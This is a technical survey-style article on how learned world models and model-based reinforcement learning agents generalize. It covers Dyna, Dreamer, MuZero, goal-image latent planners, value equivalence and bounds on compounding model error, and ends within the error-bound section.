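# Generalization of learned world models and model-based agents

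## Policies, models and the kinds of change an agent may face

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, typically a program that controls a game character or a robot, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. A model-free agent learns only how to act, or how much reward to expect from each situation. A model-based agent also learns to predict the effects of its actions, and uses these predictions to choose actions or to train a policy, the rule by which it acts. Researchers have long hoped that knowledge of how an environment works would carry over to situations the agent never trained on. Whether it does depends a lot on how those situations differ from the ones in training.

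The learned predictor is called a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) calls the term ambiguous because people apply it to both video generators and learned simulators. The narrow sense is the useful one for questions about generalization. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a learned transition function together with a reward predictor. Agents that work from camera images or screen pixels also need an encoder, a network that compresses each image into a short internal description called a latent state.

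### One small grid and three things to store about it

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action, a reward function that assigns a number to each transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of its return, R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ.

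The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives an example whose states are the 25 cells of a five-by-five board. The four actions move the agent one cell north, south, east or west. A move that would take the agent off the board leaves it in place and gives a reward of −1. Any action in cell A, in the top row, gives a reward of 10 and moves the agent to A′, at the bottom of the same column. Any action in cell B, also in the top row, gives a reward of 5 and moves the agent to B′, two cells below B. All other moves give a reward of 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

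A policy for this board is a list of 25 entries, one action (or one set of action probabilities) per cell. A value function is a list of 25 numbers, each the expected return from that cell under some policy. If the agent moves at random, A has a value of 8.8, less than its reward of 10 points, because A′ lies on the bottom edge, where random moves often lose a point. B has a value of 5.3, slightly more than its reward, because B′ lies in the interior. A dynamics model is a table of 100 entries that gives the next cell for each pair of cell and action. Rewards are in a separate table, the reward predictor.

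The Bellman equation ties these objects together:

v(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γ v(s′) ]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and the inner sum runs over next states s′ and rewards r. The value of a cell therefore combines the policy, transitions and rewards into one number, which generally isn't enough to recover them. The function p gives the joint probability of the next state and reward, and summing it over rewards gives the transition probabilities.

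### The argument for a model, and the worry

Suppose the agent has learned the best policy for the board, which is to go from A to A′, then move north four times back to A, for 10 points every five steps. Starting at A, that loop has a value of 10 / (1 − 0.9⁵), or about 24.4. If the reward at A then drops to zero, the old policy keeps following the loop for no reward, and the old values are too high in every cell. All 100 entries in the transition table are still correct, so a planner that combines the table with the new rewards can compute a better policy before the agent takes another step. The new policy is to circle through B, for 5 points every three steps and a value of about 18.5.

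*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) argues that a learned dynamics model can serve many tasks once someone redefines the goal, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning ties what it learns to one task and must start from scratch when the reward changes. In Zhu's notation, the transition probabilities depend on an environment e and the reward depends on a task g, so changing g does not change the transition probabilities.

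This is a good argument, but a limited one. A policy has to be retrained from scratch only if it was trained on a single task. Zhu defines a policy as taking the task as an input, and a network trained on many tasks may handle a new one without predicting anything. When the goal changes, the reward predictor also becomes outdated. Only the dynamics part of the world model carries over, so the agent still needs a source for the new reward.

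Coverage, meaning how much of the space of states and actions the training data contains, also matters. A policy that only circles through A uses five of the 100 cell-action pairs. An agent that settled into that loop early will have little data about B, which is where the best plan leads once A stops giving a reward. So although the transition function does not include the reward, the reward may strongly affect the data from which the agent learns that function.

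A lookup table would have blanks for state-action pairs missing from the data, but a neural network makes a prediction for every pair. A planner then searches for the action sequence with the highest predicted return. If the network wrongly predicts that a step east from some unvisited corner lands on B, the search will tend to find that step. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, describe the same failure in policies trained inside a learned model, which perform well there but fail in the actual environment, usually because they reach states far from the training data. Errors can also compound when a model takes its own predictions as input over many steps. A model-free policy may also act badly in unfamiliar states, but it does not choose each action through a search that favours a model's errors.

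### Four kinds of change

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of related environments as a contextual Markov decision process. A context, such as the seed number from which a game generates a level, stays fixed during an episode but may change between episodes. It can alter the starting states (and with them the layout), the reward, the transitions or the observations. To examine how useful a model is in each case, we can assume the agent has a perfect one, which correctly predicts every transition in its training environments.

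**New layouts under the same rules.** The walls on a board may be rearranged before each episode while the rule stays the same, so that a move succeeds unless a wall is in the way. A table indexed by cell, even one that was perfect on the old board, is now wrong next to every wall that moved. A planner can find a route across a board the agent has never seen if its model takes the wall positions as input and has learned the rule itself. The search still takes computation, and many planners look only a few moves ahead and rely on a learned value function for the rest. In that case, the value function must also generalize to the new board. A model-free network trained on enough boards might also learn to find routes in general. The definitions do not determine which of the two approaches would need fewer boards.

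**New rewards under the same dynamics.** This is the case where A stops yielding a reward. A perfect model helps most here, because it provides everything the planner needs except the new reward. Kirk and colleagues note that when rewards vary, a policy also often needs some indication of the current goal, since otherwise no single policy could solve all the tasks. A fair comparison therefore gives the planner and the policy the same information about what has changed.

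**Changed dynamics.** If a wind pushes every move one cell further east, a perfect model of the calm board becomes wrong, and a planner that uses it will run into the edge. Each mismatch between the predicted and observed cell shows which entry in the model needs correcting, but finding these mismatches requires experience on the windy board. If training included winds of many strengths, a model or policy with memory could infer the current strength from the first few moves. Zhu points out that past transitions help a policy identify an unknown environment even when the agent sees the full physical state.

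**Changed appearance.** Suppose the agent sees a picture of the board and somebody repaints the board. The transitions between cells stay the same, so the dynamics model remains perfect. But the encoder may map the picture of one cell to the latent state of another, and the model then predicts correctly from the wrong starting point. The perfect dynamics model doesn't help until the encoder works on the repainted board. A model-free agent runs the same risk in the layers of its network that process the image.

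Real tasks combine these kinds of change. In the survey's example of a self-driving car, a new destination changes the reward, a new city changes the starting states, weather and light change what the car observes, and the road surface changes how it moves.

Test environments do not cover the four kinds of change evenly. Of the 55 that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 varied the state, 29 the observations, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics, with many varying several at once. Only one varied the dynamics alone, and none varied the reward alone. According to the survey, this is because rearranging objects or altering a simulator's rendering is easier than building an adjustable physics engine or specifying a changing goal. The catalogue is some years old, but the imbalance matters when weighing the evidence, because the case for models is strongest when the reward changes, and early benchmarks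 rarely isolated that change.

### Learning faster and generalizing better

An agent is sample-efficient if it learns a task from little experience, and it generalizes if it does well in situations outside its training. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other, though people often credit models with both and can easily confuse the two. Imagined practice on the five-by-five board may let an agent find the A loop after fewer real moves, but that would not show how well it would do on a board with walls. Oh likewise treats data efficiency and reuse across tasks as separate benefits.

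Kirk and colleagues add a related quantity, context efficiency, which concerns how many different environments an agent trains on rather than how many steps it takes. An agent could need few steps but many environments, or the reverse. The protocol they describe for Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games with computer-generated levels, limits both. An agent trains for 25 million steps on a fixed set of 200 levels and then plays levels from the full distribution.

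The usual measure of the shortfall is the generalization gap, the expected return on the training environments minus that on the test environments. A random policy has a gap of about zero but performs poorly in both sets of environments, so the survey recommends test performance as the main measure and the gap as a supplement.

A test is zero-shot if the agent faces the new situation without any further training. With fine-tuning, the agent continues to learn from data gathered in that situation. *Explore-Go* (2024) uses a zero-shot setting in which training and test tasks come from the same distribution. Kirk and colleagues allow the distributions to differ, so the tests can be harder, with familiar factors in unseen combinations or values beyond the range seen in training. They also permit a policy with memory to adjust within an episode, since its weights do not change.

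Planning with a fixed model and a new reward is clearly zero-shot. An agent that trains a new policy inside its model is harder to classify, because it collects no data from the new task but does update a network, sometimes for a long time. "Generalization" also had a much weaker meaning in older reinforcement learning papers, where it meant coping with new states inside the same environment.

### From rats to neural networks

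The idea that an animal might learn the layout of a place separately from what it wants there goes back at least to the psychologist Edward Tolman. His 1948 article "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men" discussed rats that had wandered through a maze without reward and then ran it with few errors once food appeared. In modern terms, the reward changed while the transitions stayed the same. Modern authors like to claim Tolman as a forerunner, but this calls for some caution, as Delmore's *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* argues that reading the article through later cognitive psychology badly distorts it.

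In 1990 Richard Sutton built the idea into a learning program called Dyna. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* describes the program, which had a policy, an evaluation function (now called a value function) and a world model, each with its own learning process. After every real step in a six-by-nine maze, the program took k imaginary steps in its model and learned from them in the same way. With k = 0, it learned by trial and error alone, and halfway through its second trip it had a useful action only for the last step before the goal. With k = 100, it generally found the shortest path by the fourth trip. The imaginary steps clearly improved sample efficiency in this one maze.

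Sutton also changed the maze during learning, with ten imaginary steps per real one. When a barrier closed the short path after 1,000 steps, the original version of Dyna earned almost nothing more, although it had a model. Two versions based on Q-learning, which stores a value for each pair of state and action, found the longer way round after about 800 steps. In another maze, a shortcut opened after 3,000 steps. Only one version found it, the one that gave itself a bonus for actions it had not tried in a long time. The others missed it partly because their outdated model still had a wall where the shortcut now was, so planning gave them no reason to look there. A companion paper, *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, describes planning with "ofttimes incorrect world models". All the adaptation in these experiments came from further learning in the changed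 maze, so none of them was a zero-shot test. Sutton also acknowledged that the mazes were small enough to store in tables and explore completely.

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed at about the same time that a neural network could serve as the model. The approach drew much wider attention in 2018, when Ha and Schmidhuber applied it to video games seen as raw pixels. For a car-racing game, they recorded 10,000 episodes of random driving, trained an encoder to compress each frame into 32 numbers, and trained a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, to predict the next compressed frame. They did all this without using the reward. They then trained a controller of only 867 parameters to maximize the reward, giving it the compressed frame and the network's memory as inputs. It averaged 906 points over 100 random tracks, compared with 632 for a controller that saw only the compressed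 frame.

The racing agent never planned ahead, so the gain came entirely from a better description of the situation. The racing tracks differed from trial to trial, which is a mild test of new layouts, though all came from the same generator. In a second game, a version of Doom, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside the model and then moved it to the real game. A model learned without rewards is the natural candidate for reuse on a new goal, but Ha and Schmidhuber trained a separate model for each game and used each for only one task.

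## How Dreamer, MuZero and latent planners learn and use a model

Some later agents search their model for a good sequence of actions before moving, which neither of Ha and Schmidhuber's agents did. Others train inside the model, as the Doom agent did. The designs therefore differ in which learned parts have to work in a new situation.

### Three uses of a model

A model can serve purely as an extra training signal. The network that feeds the policy also learns to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action, which encourages it to keep the information that determines how the environment changes. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as an auxiliary task, along with inverse models, which predict the action from two successive latent states and so favour features that the agent can control. The agent need not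 use any of these predictions when it acts. For example, the methods in *Spectral Representation-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extract representations that reflect the dynamics but do no planning, which saves computation.

An agent can use a model to generate imagined experience, as in Sutton's Dyna, and learn a policy or a value function from it. Or it can plan at decision time, searching over action sequences in the model whenever it has to act. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) makes the same division between methods that plan with the model and methods that use it to speed up policy learning. One agent may do both, as *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) points out.

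How an agent uses its model affects how quickly it can respond to a new reward. A planner can use the new reward immediately, whereas an agent that learns from imagined experience must first train again in its model. If the model was only a training signal, the agent has to learn the new task much as a model-free agent would, though perhaps starting with better features.

### Dreamer: a policy that practises in latent space

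Dreamer is a family of agents that learn their behaviour from imagined experience. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the third version. Its latent state has two parts, a recurrent memory h and a set of discrete codes z for the current image. At each time step t, the world model does the following:

1. A recurrent network computes hₜ from the previous memory, the previous codes and the last action.
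2. The encoder takes hₜ and the new image xₜ, produces a probability distribution q over the codes, and draws zₜ from it.
3. The dynamics predictor produces its own distribution p over the codes from hₜ alone, without the image.
4. Further networks take hₜ and zₜ and predict the reward rₜ, a flag cₜ for whether the episode continues, and the image itself.

A weighted sum of three losses trains all these networks together:

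L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 L_rep

L_pred = −ln p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(cₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

L_dyn = max(1, KL[sg(q) ‖ p])

L_rep = max(1, KL[q ‖ sg(p)])

The prediction loss L_pred is low when the model assigns high probability to the actual image, reward and continuation flag. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. The stop-gradient operator sg treats its argument as a constant, so L_dyn moves the dynamics predictor toward the encoder, while L_rep moves the encoder toward codes that are easier to predict. L_rep has a tenth of the weight of L_dyn.

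If the encoder gave every image the same code, the codes would be easy to predict but useless. The image term in L_pred discourages this, because the decoder can't reconstruct different images from the same code. The floor of 1 in the other two losses also helps, because once the divergence falls below it, those losses stop changing the networks and training concentrates on L_pred.

The drawback of reconstruction is that the latent state has to describe a patterned wall as well as the robot in front of it. But reconstruction also makes the latent state less dependent on one task. On 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues stopped either the reconstruction gradients or the reward and value gradients from shaping the latent state, and found that Dreamer's performance depended mainly on reconstruction. A latent state that depends little on the reward is a better candidate for reuse when the reward changes,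 although this experiment did not change the reward.

The policy (the "actor") and the value function (the "critic") learn from latent rollouts. Each rollout starts from the latent state of a stored observation. At each step, the actor picks an action, the recurrent network updates the memory, the dynamics predictor supplies the codes in place of the encoder, and the reward predictor predicts the reward. The rollout runs for 16 steps and uses no new images.

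The critic then trains toward a λ-return, a target that blends the predicted rewards with the critic's own estimates for later states. At λ = 1, the target for the first state is the discounted sum of predicted rewards plus the discounted value of the last state. Lower settings of λ give more weight to the critic's estimates along the way. The actor minimizes

−sg((R − v) / max(1, S)) ln π(a | s) − η H

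where R is the λ-return, v is the critic's estimate, S is a running measure of the spread of returns, and H is the entropy of the policy, a measure of its randomness. The first term makes an action more likely if its return exceeded the critic's estimate and less likely if it fell short. The second, with a small weight η, keeps the policy exploring.

Dreamer's discount factor is 0.997, so the value of a state 16 steps ahead still has a weight of about 0.95. If every step brought the same reward, the imagined steps would account for at most about 5 percent of the return, and the critic would supply the rest. Even if the dynamics model predicted every imagined step correctly in an unfamiliar level, a poor critic could therefore still mislead the actor.

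When Dreamer acts, it runs the encoder and the recurrent network and samples an action from the actor, but it does not roll the model forward to compare actions. On the five-by-five board, a trained Dreamer agent would keep walking to A after the reward there had vanished, until it had corrected its reward predictor and retrained the actor and critic on imagined trajectories.

### MuZero: tree search in a learned game

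MuZero plans at decision time. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, developed it from AlphaZero, a program that searches with the actual rules of a board game. MuZero replaces those rules with three learned functions:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ) (representation)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ) (dynamics)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ) (prediction)

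The representation function h turns past observations into a latent state s⁰. The dynamics function g takes a latent state and a hypothetical action, and returns a reward and the next latent state. The prediction function f gives a policy p and a value v for any latent state. The loss trains all three at once:

l = Σₖ [ lʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + lᵛ(Gₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + lᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) ] + c‖θ‖²

The sum runs from k = 0 to K, and K is 5 in the published experiments. Training takes a stretch of recorded play, encodes the observations up to time t, and applies g five times with the actions the agent took. At each step, the loss compares the predicted reward with the observed reward u, the predicted value with a target G, and the predicted policy with π, the move probabilities the tree search recommended at that step. In board games, G is the final result. In Atari games, it is the discounted sum of the next n rewards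 plus the search's value estimate n steps later. The last term penalizes large network weights.

MuZero's loss has no term for matching the latent state sᵏ to an encoding of the real observation at time t + k, and no term for reconstructing an image. The latent state therefore needs to carry only information that helps predict rewards, values and policies.

To choose a move, MuZero runs many simulations through a tree of action sequences that starts at s⁰. At each node, the simulation follows the action with the highest score

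Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average return after action a over earlier simulations, on a scale from 0 to 1. N(s, a) is the number of times those simulations took action a, and N(s) is the total count over all actions at the node. The factor c starts at 1.25 and grows very slowly. P(s, a) is the policy prior, the probability that the prediction function gave to action a before the search examined it. When a simulation reaches an unexplored edge, one call to g supplies the reward and next latent state, and one call to f supplies a value and a new set of priors. The search then updates the averages on the path back to the root. After 800 simulations in a board game or 50 in an Atari game, the agent picks its action according to the visit counts at the root.

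Suppose a node has two actions with the same average return of 0.5. Left has a prior of 0.9 and eight visits, and right has a prior of 0.1 and one visit. With nine visits in total, left scores 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.9 × 3/9, or about 0.88, and right scores 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.1 × 3/2, or about 0.69, so the search tries left for the ninth time. Right would get the next visit only if its average return were almost 0.19 higher than left's.

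Without such a prior, a search with a few hundred simulations would spread them thinly over the many legal moves in Go. He et al. also found that the prior steers the search toward actions whose consequences the model predicts more accurately. But the prior is also learned in training, so in an unfamiliar level it may give the right action a very low probability. The search will then seldom test that action, even if the dynamics function would have predicted its effect correctly.

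Search also provides the policy targets in the loss, so MuZero uses its model for learning as well as for acting. During a search, nothing checks the learned rules against the real ones. AlphaZero's simulator rules out illegal moves throughout the tree, whereas MuZero filters them only at the root and below that relies on the network having learned which moves never occur.

### What a value-equivalent model may leave out

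A model of this kind can be useful for planning and still be a poor description of the environment. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise with the Bellman operator, which is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation applied to any function v of the state:

(T_π v)(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) v(s′) ]

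The inner sum runs over next states s′. A learned model has its own rewards and transition probabilities, and so its own operator T̃_π. The model is value-equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, if

T̃_π v = T_π v for every π in Π and every v in V.

If a function gives two cells of a board the same value, a model that confuses those cells still passes the value-equivalence test for that function. Adding a function that gives them different values rules the model out. Grimm and colleagues derived a bound on how many free numbers remain in the model as functions are added. On a board with 25 cells and four actions, a full table of transition probabilities has 2,400 free numbers. Suppose the test uses four policies, each of which always moves in a different direction, and ten functions, none of which is a weighted sum of the others. If the rewards are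 known, a model that passes has at most 1,500 free numbers left. With 25 such functions it has none, and only the true transition table passes.

The argument for stopping short of that point is that a network has limited capacity. The usual way to fit a dynamics model is maximum likelihood, which makes the observed transitions as probable as possible. Grimm and colleagues proved that this method can miss a value-equivalent model even when one is among the candidates, because it uses capacity on transitions that don't affect planning.

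*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) introduces a weaker definition, which requires only that the model give each policy in Π its correct value function. Many different models usually satisfy this, even when Π contains every policy. If a model gets the values of all deterministic policies right, any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment. The paper also shows that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's loss is an upper bound on the error in proper value equivalence.

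Such a model may ignore the background of an image, or any other part of the state that does not affect the values in question. For example, if a lamp beside the five-by-five board blinks regularly but does not affect the reward, the model may predict any blinking pattern, or none, for policies whose actions do not depend on the lamp. This is an advantage if the lamp later changes, provided that the encoder discards it. But if a new task rewards the agent for reaching A only while the lamp is on, the guarantee of an optimal policy no longer applies, because it covered the old reward. The latent state may also contain no information about the lamp, which the agent would need to learn the new reward.

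*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that training MuZero only on the rewards of one task can lead to memorization and limit generalization across tasks. The theory partly supports this worry but does not show how much information about other tasks a trained network retains. The guarantee also assumes that the model is correct for all relevant policies, while MuZero trains on data from the policies it has followed.

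### Planners that aim for a goal image

A third group of designs removes the reward from training altogether. Their models learn from recorded observations and actions, and a user specifies a task afterward by supplying an image of the desired outcome. They follow the joint-embedding predictive architecture, which encodes both the current and the next observation and makes its prediction in the latent space:

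zₜ = enc(oₜ), ẑₜ₊₁ = pred(zₜ, aₜ), loss = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖²

The loss is the squared distance between the predicted and actual latent states. An encoder can bring this loss to zero by mapping every image to the same point, a failure called collapse. The designs differ mainly in how they prevent it.

*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced PLDM (Planning with a Latent Dynamics Model). PLDM trains its encoder and predictor together, with five terms added to the prediction loss. The first two penalize any latent dimension that varies too little, either across the examples in a training batch or over time. The third penalizes correlations between dimensions, so that they don't all store the same information. The fourth trains an inverse model to recover the action from two successive latent states, and the fifth keeps successive states close together.

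*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by keeping the encoder fixed and training only the predictor on the agent's data. The encoder is DINOv2, a vision network that other researchers had already trained on a large, varied collection of images. It divides an image into a grid of 14 by 14 patches and describes each with 384 numbers. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that with features learned from such varied images, a model needs data covering less of each task.

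Reconstruction does not always help. Adding an image-reconstruction loss to the training of DINO-WM's predictor lowered success on a block-pushing task from 92 to 80 percent. This is compatible with the finding that reconstruction helps Dreamer, because Dreamer has to learn its encoder from scratch, while DINO-WM starts with one that already extracts useful features.

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) returns to training the encoder from pixels but replaces PLDM's extra terms with a single penalty. This penalty projects the latent states in a batch onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far each projection departs from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. If the encoder collapses, the projections in each direction all land on one point, and the penalty is large. The loss is the prediction error plus 0.1 times this penalty. Training is easier to set up because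 there is one weight to tune instead of several. However, the bell curve may suit some environments badly, which Maes and colleagues suggest as a possible reason for LeWorldModel's weaker results in a simple two-room environment, where two numbers describe the agent's position.

To plan, DINO-WM and LeWorldModel encode the goal image as z_g and search for the action sequence that minimizes ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖², the squared distance between the goal and the last predicted state of an H-step rollout. PLDM sums the distances at all steps of the rollout, which favours plans that approach the goal early. Changing the goal requires only a new image. Sobal and colleagues also made their agent avoid a place by reversing the sign of the cost, without retraining.

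This cost replaces both the reward predictor and the value function. It works well if states that are close in latent space are also a few actions apart. When a wall separates an agent from its goal, the agent's current image may look much like the goal image, even though the route through the door first leads away from the goal. A planner that looks only a few steps ahead could get stuck at the wall even with a perfect dynamics model, because it has no value function to estimate what lies beyond the last predicted step. In three of their four test environments, Maes and colleagues took each goal from 25 time steps later in the same recorded trajectory, which is exactly how far one of their plans reaches, so these tests provide little evidence about more distant goals. A goal image also cannot directly express some tasks, such as collecting as many coins as possible.

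### One planning step in numbers

DINO-WM and LeWorldModel search for actions with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples plans, keeps the best and samples again near them. Take a cart on a straight track whose latent state is a single number, its position. The cart is at 0 and the goal image encodes to 2. The learned dynamics model adds each action to the position, and a plan consists of two actions. In the first round, the planner draws six plans from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for each action:

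| Plan | First action | Second action | Predicted end | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.36 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 6.25 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 | 7.84 |
| 5 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3.24 |
| 6 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.7 | 1.69 |

The planner keeps the two best plans, 1 and 3, known as the elites. Their average is 0.9 for both actions, and their standard deviations are 0.5 for the first action and 0.1 for the second. In the next round, the planner draws six new plans from a distribution with these means and standard deviations, and most of them end near 1.8. After a fixed number of rounds, the planner uses the mean of the final distribution as its plan.

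Suppose the planner stops after this one round and the cart executes only the first action, 0.9. Its wheels slip, and the next camera image encodes to 0.7. Under model-predictive control, the planner then replans from 0.7 instead of the predicted 0.9. This corrects the starting point, but the model still overestimates every move. Even so, in a DINO-WM test with two rooms and a door, the agent succeeded 74 percent of the time when it carried out its whole plan without replanning and 96 percent when it replanned along the way.

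Real planners use many more samples. LeWorldModel draws 300 candidate plans per round, keeps 30 elites and, on the block-pushing task, runs 30 rounds with plans of five steps. Choosing one plan therefore takes 45,000 one-step predictions, so the size of the latent state matters. LeWorldModel describes an image with 192 numbers and finishes planning in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. PLDM uses a related sampling method that takes a weighted average of plans, with weights based on their cost. It needs about 13 seconds to plan through a 200-step episode that a model-free policy completes in about 0.1 seconds. The cross-entropy method does not guarantee the best plan and becomes harder to apply as the number of action dimensions grows.

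### The parts that must generalize

Any learned part of an agent can fail in a new situation while the others still work. The goal-image planners have the fewest learned parts, but they depend heavily on distances in their latent space. Dreamer and MuZero can pursue any reward they have trained on and can account for rewards beyond the end of a rollout, but their reward predictor, value function and policy must also work in the new situation.

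| Design | What shapes the latent state | Reward predictor | Value function | Policy | What a new goal requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | Mainly image reconstruction, with reward and latent prediction | Yes | Yes, the critic | Yes, chooses every action | A new reward predictor, then more practice in the model |
| MuZero | Reward, value and policy prediction | Yes, inside the dynamics function | Yes, at the leaves of the search | Yes, as the prior | New reward, value and policy predictions, and possibly new latent states |
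| PLDM | Latent prediction and five further terms | No | No | No | A new goal image or cost |
| DINO-WM | Earlier training on other images | No | No | No | A new goal image |
| LeWorldModel | Latent prediction and one further term | No | No | No | A new goal image |

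## Theory of how model errors grow over a rollout

Dreamer, MuZero and the goal-image planners all apply a dynamics model repeatedly to its own predictions. In an unfamiliar situation each prediction is likely to be less accurate, and the effect of an early error depends on whether later steps amplify or reduce it. Researchers call the growth of error over these steps compounding error. Some bounds on it are based on how often the model is wrong, and others on how far off its predictions are.

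### The simulation lemma

The basic result assumes a fixed policy, rewards between 0 and R_max that are the same in the model and the environment, and a one-step model error of at most ε everywhere. The error is measured in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the environment assign to any set of next states. For example, if a step north succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent in place, but the model gives success a probability of 0.9, the error is 0.1.

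Let V be the policy's value in the environment and V̂ its value in the model. Now imagine trajectories in which the environment supplies the first j transitions and the model supplies the rest, and let Wⱼ be their expected return. W₀ is V̂, and Wⱼ approaches V as j grows, so

V̂ − V = (W₀ − W₁) + (W₁ − W₂) + (W₂ − W₃) + …

Everything in between cancels, which is why this is called a telescoping sum. Wⱼ and Wⱼ₊₁ differ in only one transition, after which both continue in the model:

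Wⱼ − Wⱼ₊₁ = γʲ⁺¹ E[ Σ (P̂(s′|s, a) − P(s′|s, a)) V̂(s′) ]

P̂ and P are the model's and the environment's transition probabilities, the sum runs over next states s′, and E averages over the states and actions that the policy reaches after j real steps. Since V̂ lies between 0 and R_max/(1 − γ), moving a fraction ε of the probability between states changes the average by at most εR_max/(1 − γ). The factors γ + γ² + γ³ + … add up to γ/(1 − γ), which gives the simulation lemma:

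|V̂ − V| ≤ γεR_max / (1 − γ)²

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) in the bound reflects how many steps the model can get wrong, and the other reflects how much future reward one mistake can affect. With γ = 0.99, the largest possible value is 100 R_max. A one-step error of 0.001 then gives a bound of 9.9 R_max, about a tenth of the range. An error of 0.01 gives 99 R_max, which is nearly the full range, so the bound is almost uninformative.

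Errors in the reward predictor matter much less, because they don't change which states the rollout visits. A reward error of 1 percent of R_max at every step adds at most R_max to the value error.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that the standard bound overcounts. It charges for a full loss of future reward at every step, although a trajectory that has already gone wrong has no more to lose. They tracked the overlap between the real and predicted distributions of states instead, which is at least (1 − ε)ᵗ after t steps. With exact rewards, this gives

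|V̂ − V| ≤ R_max [ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) ]

For the same two errors, 0.001 and 0.01, the bound is now about 9.0 R_max and 49.7 R_max, respectively. No better bound is possible under these assumptions, because Lobel and Parr give an example that reaches it. In their example, the environment gives the maximum reward at every step, but the model wrongly predicts a probability ε, at each step, of entering a state that gives no further reward.

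A similar correction applies to rollouts of fixed length. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) bounds the total-variation error after H steps by the smaller of Hε and 1. With ε = 0.01 and H = 100, that bound allows the two distributions not to overlap at all, whereas Lobel and Parr's argument guarantees an overlap of about 37 percent.

Model-free methods also accumulate errors, so these results do not by themselves count against models. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) points out that, for almost all algorithms that learn from single transitions, error relative to the largest possible value grows at least linearly with the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). The simulation lemma's error bound grows linearly on this scale. When the task is to find a good policy, popular model-free methods often have error bounds that grow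 with the square of the horizon.

### A new policy can invalidate the bound

The average E in the derivation covers only the states and actions that the policy under evaluation reaches in the real environment. The model can be wrong elsewhere without affecting the result. But training controls the error on the training data, which another policy may have collected.

Jiang shows that if the new policy visits every state-action pair at most C times as often as the data does, the model's average error under that policy is at most C times its average error on the data. With C = 10, an average error of 0.001 in training could become 0.01 under the new policy, and the standard bound at γ = 0.99 would rise from 9.9 R_max to 99 R_max. If the new policy uses a pair that the data lacks, C is infinite and Jiang's lemma gives no guarantee. This happens on the five-by-five board when the data comes only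 from the loop through A and the plan leads to B.

The same problem arises with a new reward, which usually calls for a new policy, and with a new layout, which changes the states. How fast the error rises outside the training data depends on the network and the data's coverage, and has to be measured.

### When small distances grow

Total variation does not account for how far a wrong prediction is from the true outcome. If a model predicts with certainty that a robot's hand will stop one millimetre from where it actually stops, its total-variation error is 1, the same as if it had predicted that the hand would stop in another room.

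Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore used the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Let Δ be the largest one-step error by this measure, and let K be the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states, known as the Lipschitz constant. At each step, the existing error grows by at most a factor of K and the model adds at most Δ. After n steps with a fixed sequence of actions, the error is therefore at most

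Δ (1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹)

With a one-step error of 1 millimetre, the bound in millimetres is:

| Steps | K = 0.9 | K = 1 | K = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1 | 5 | 7.4 |
| 20 | 8.8 | 20 | 187 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 50 | about 45,500 |

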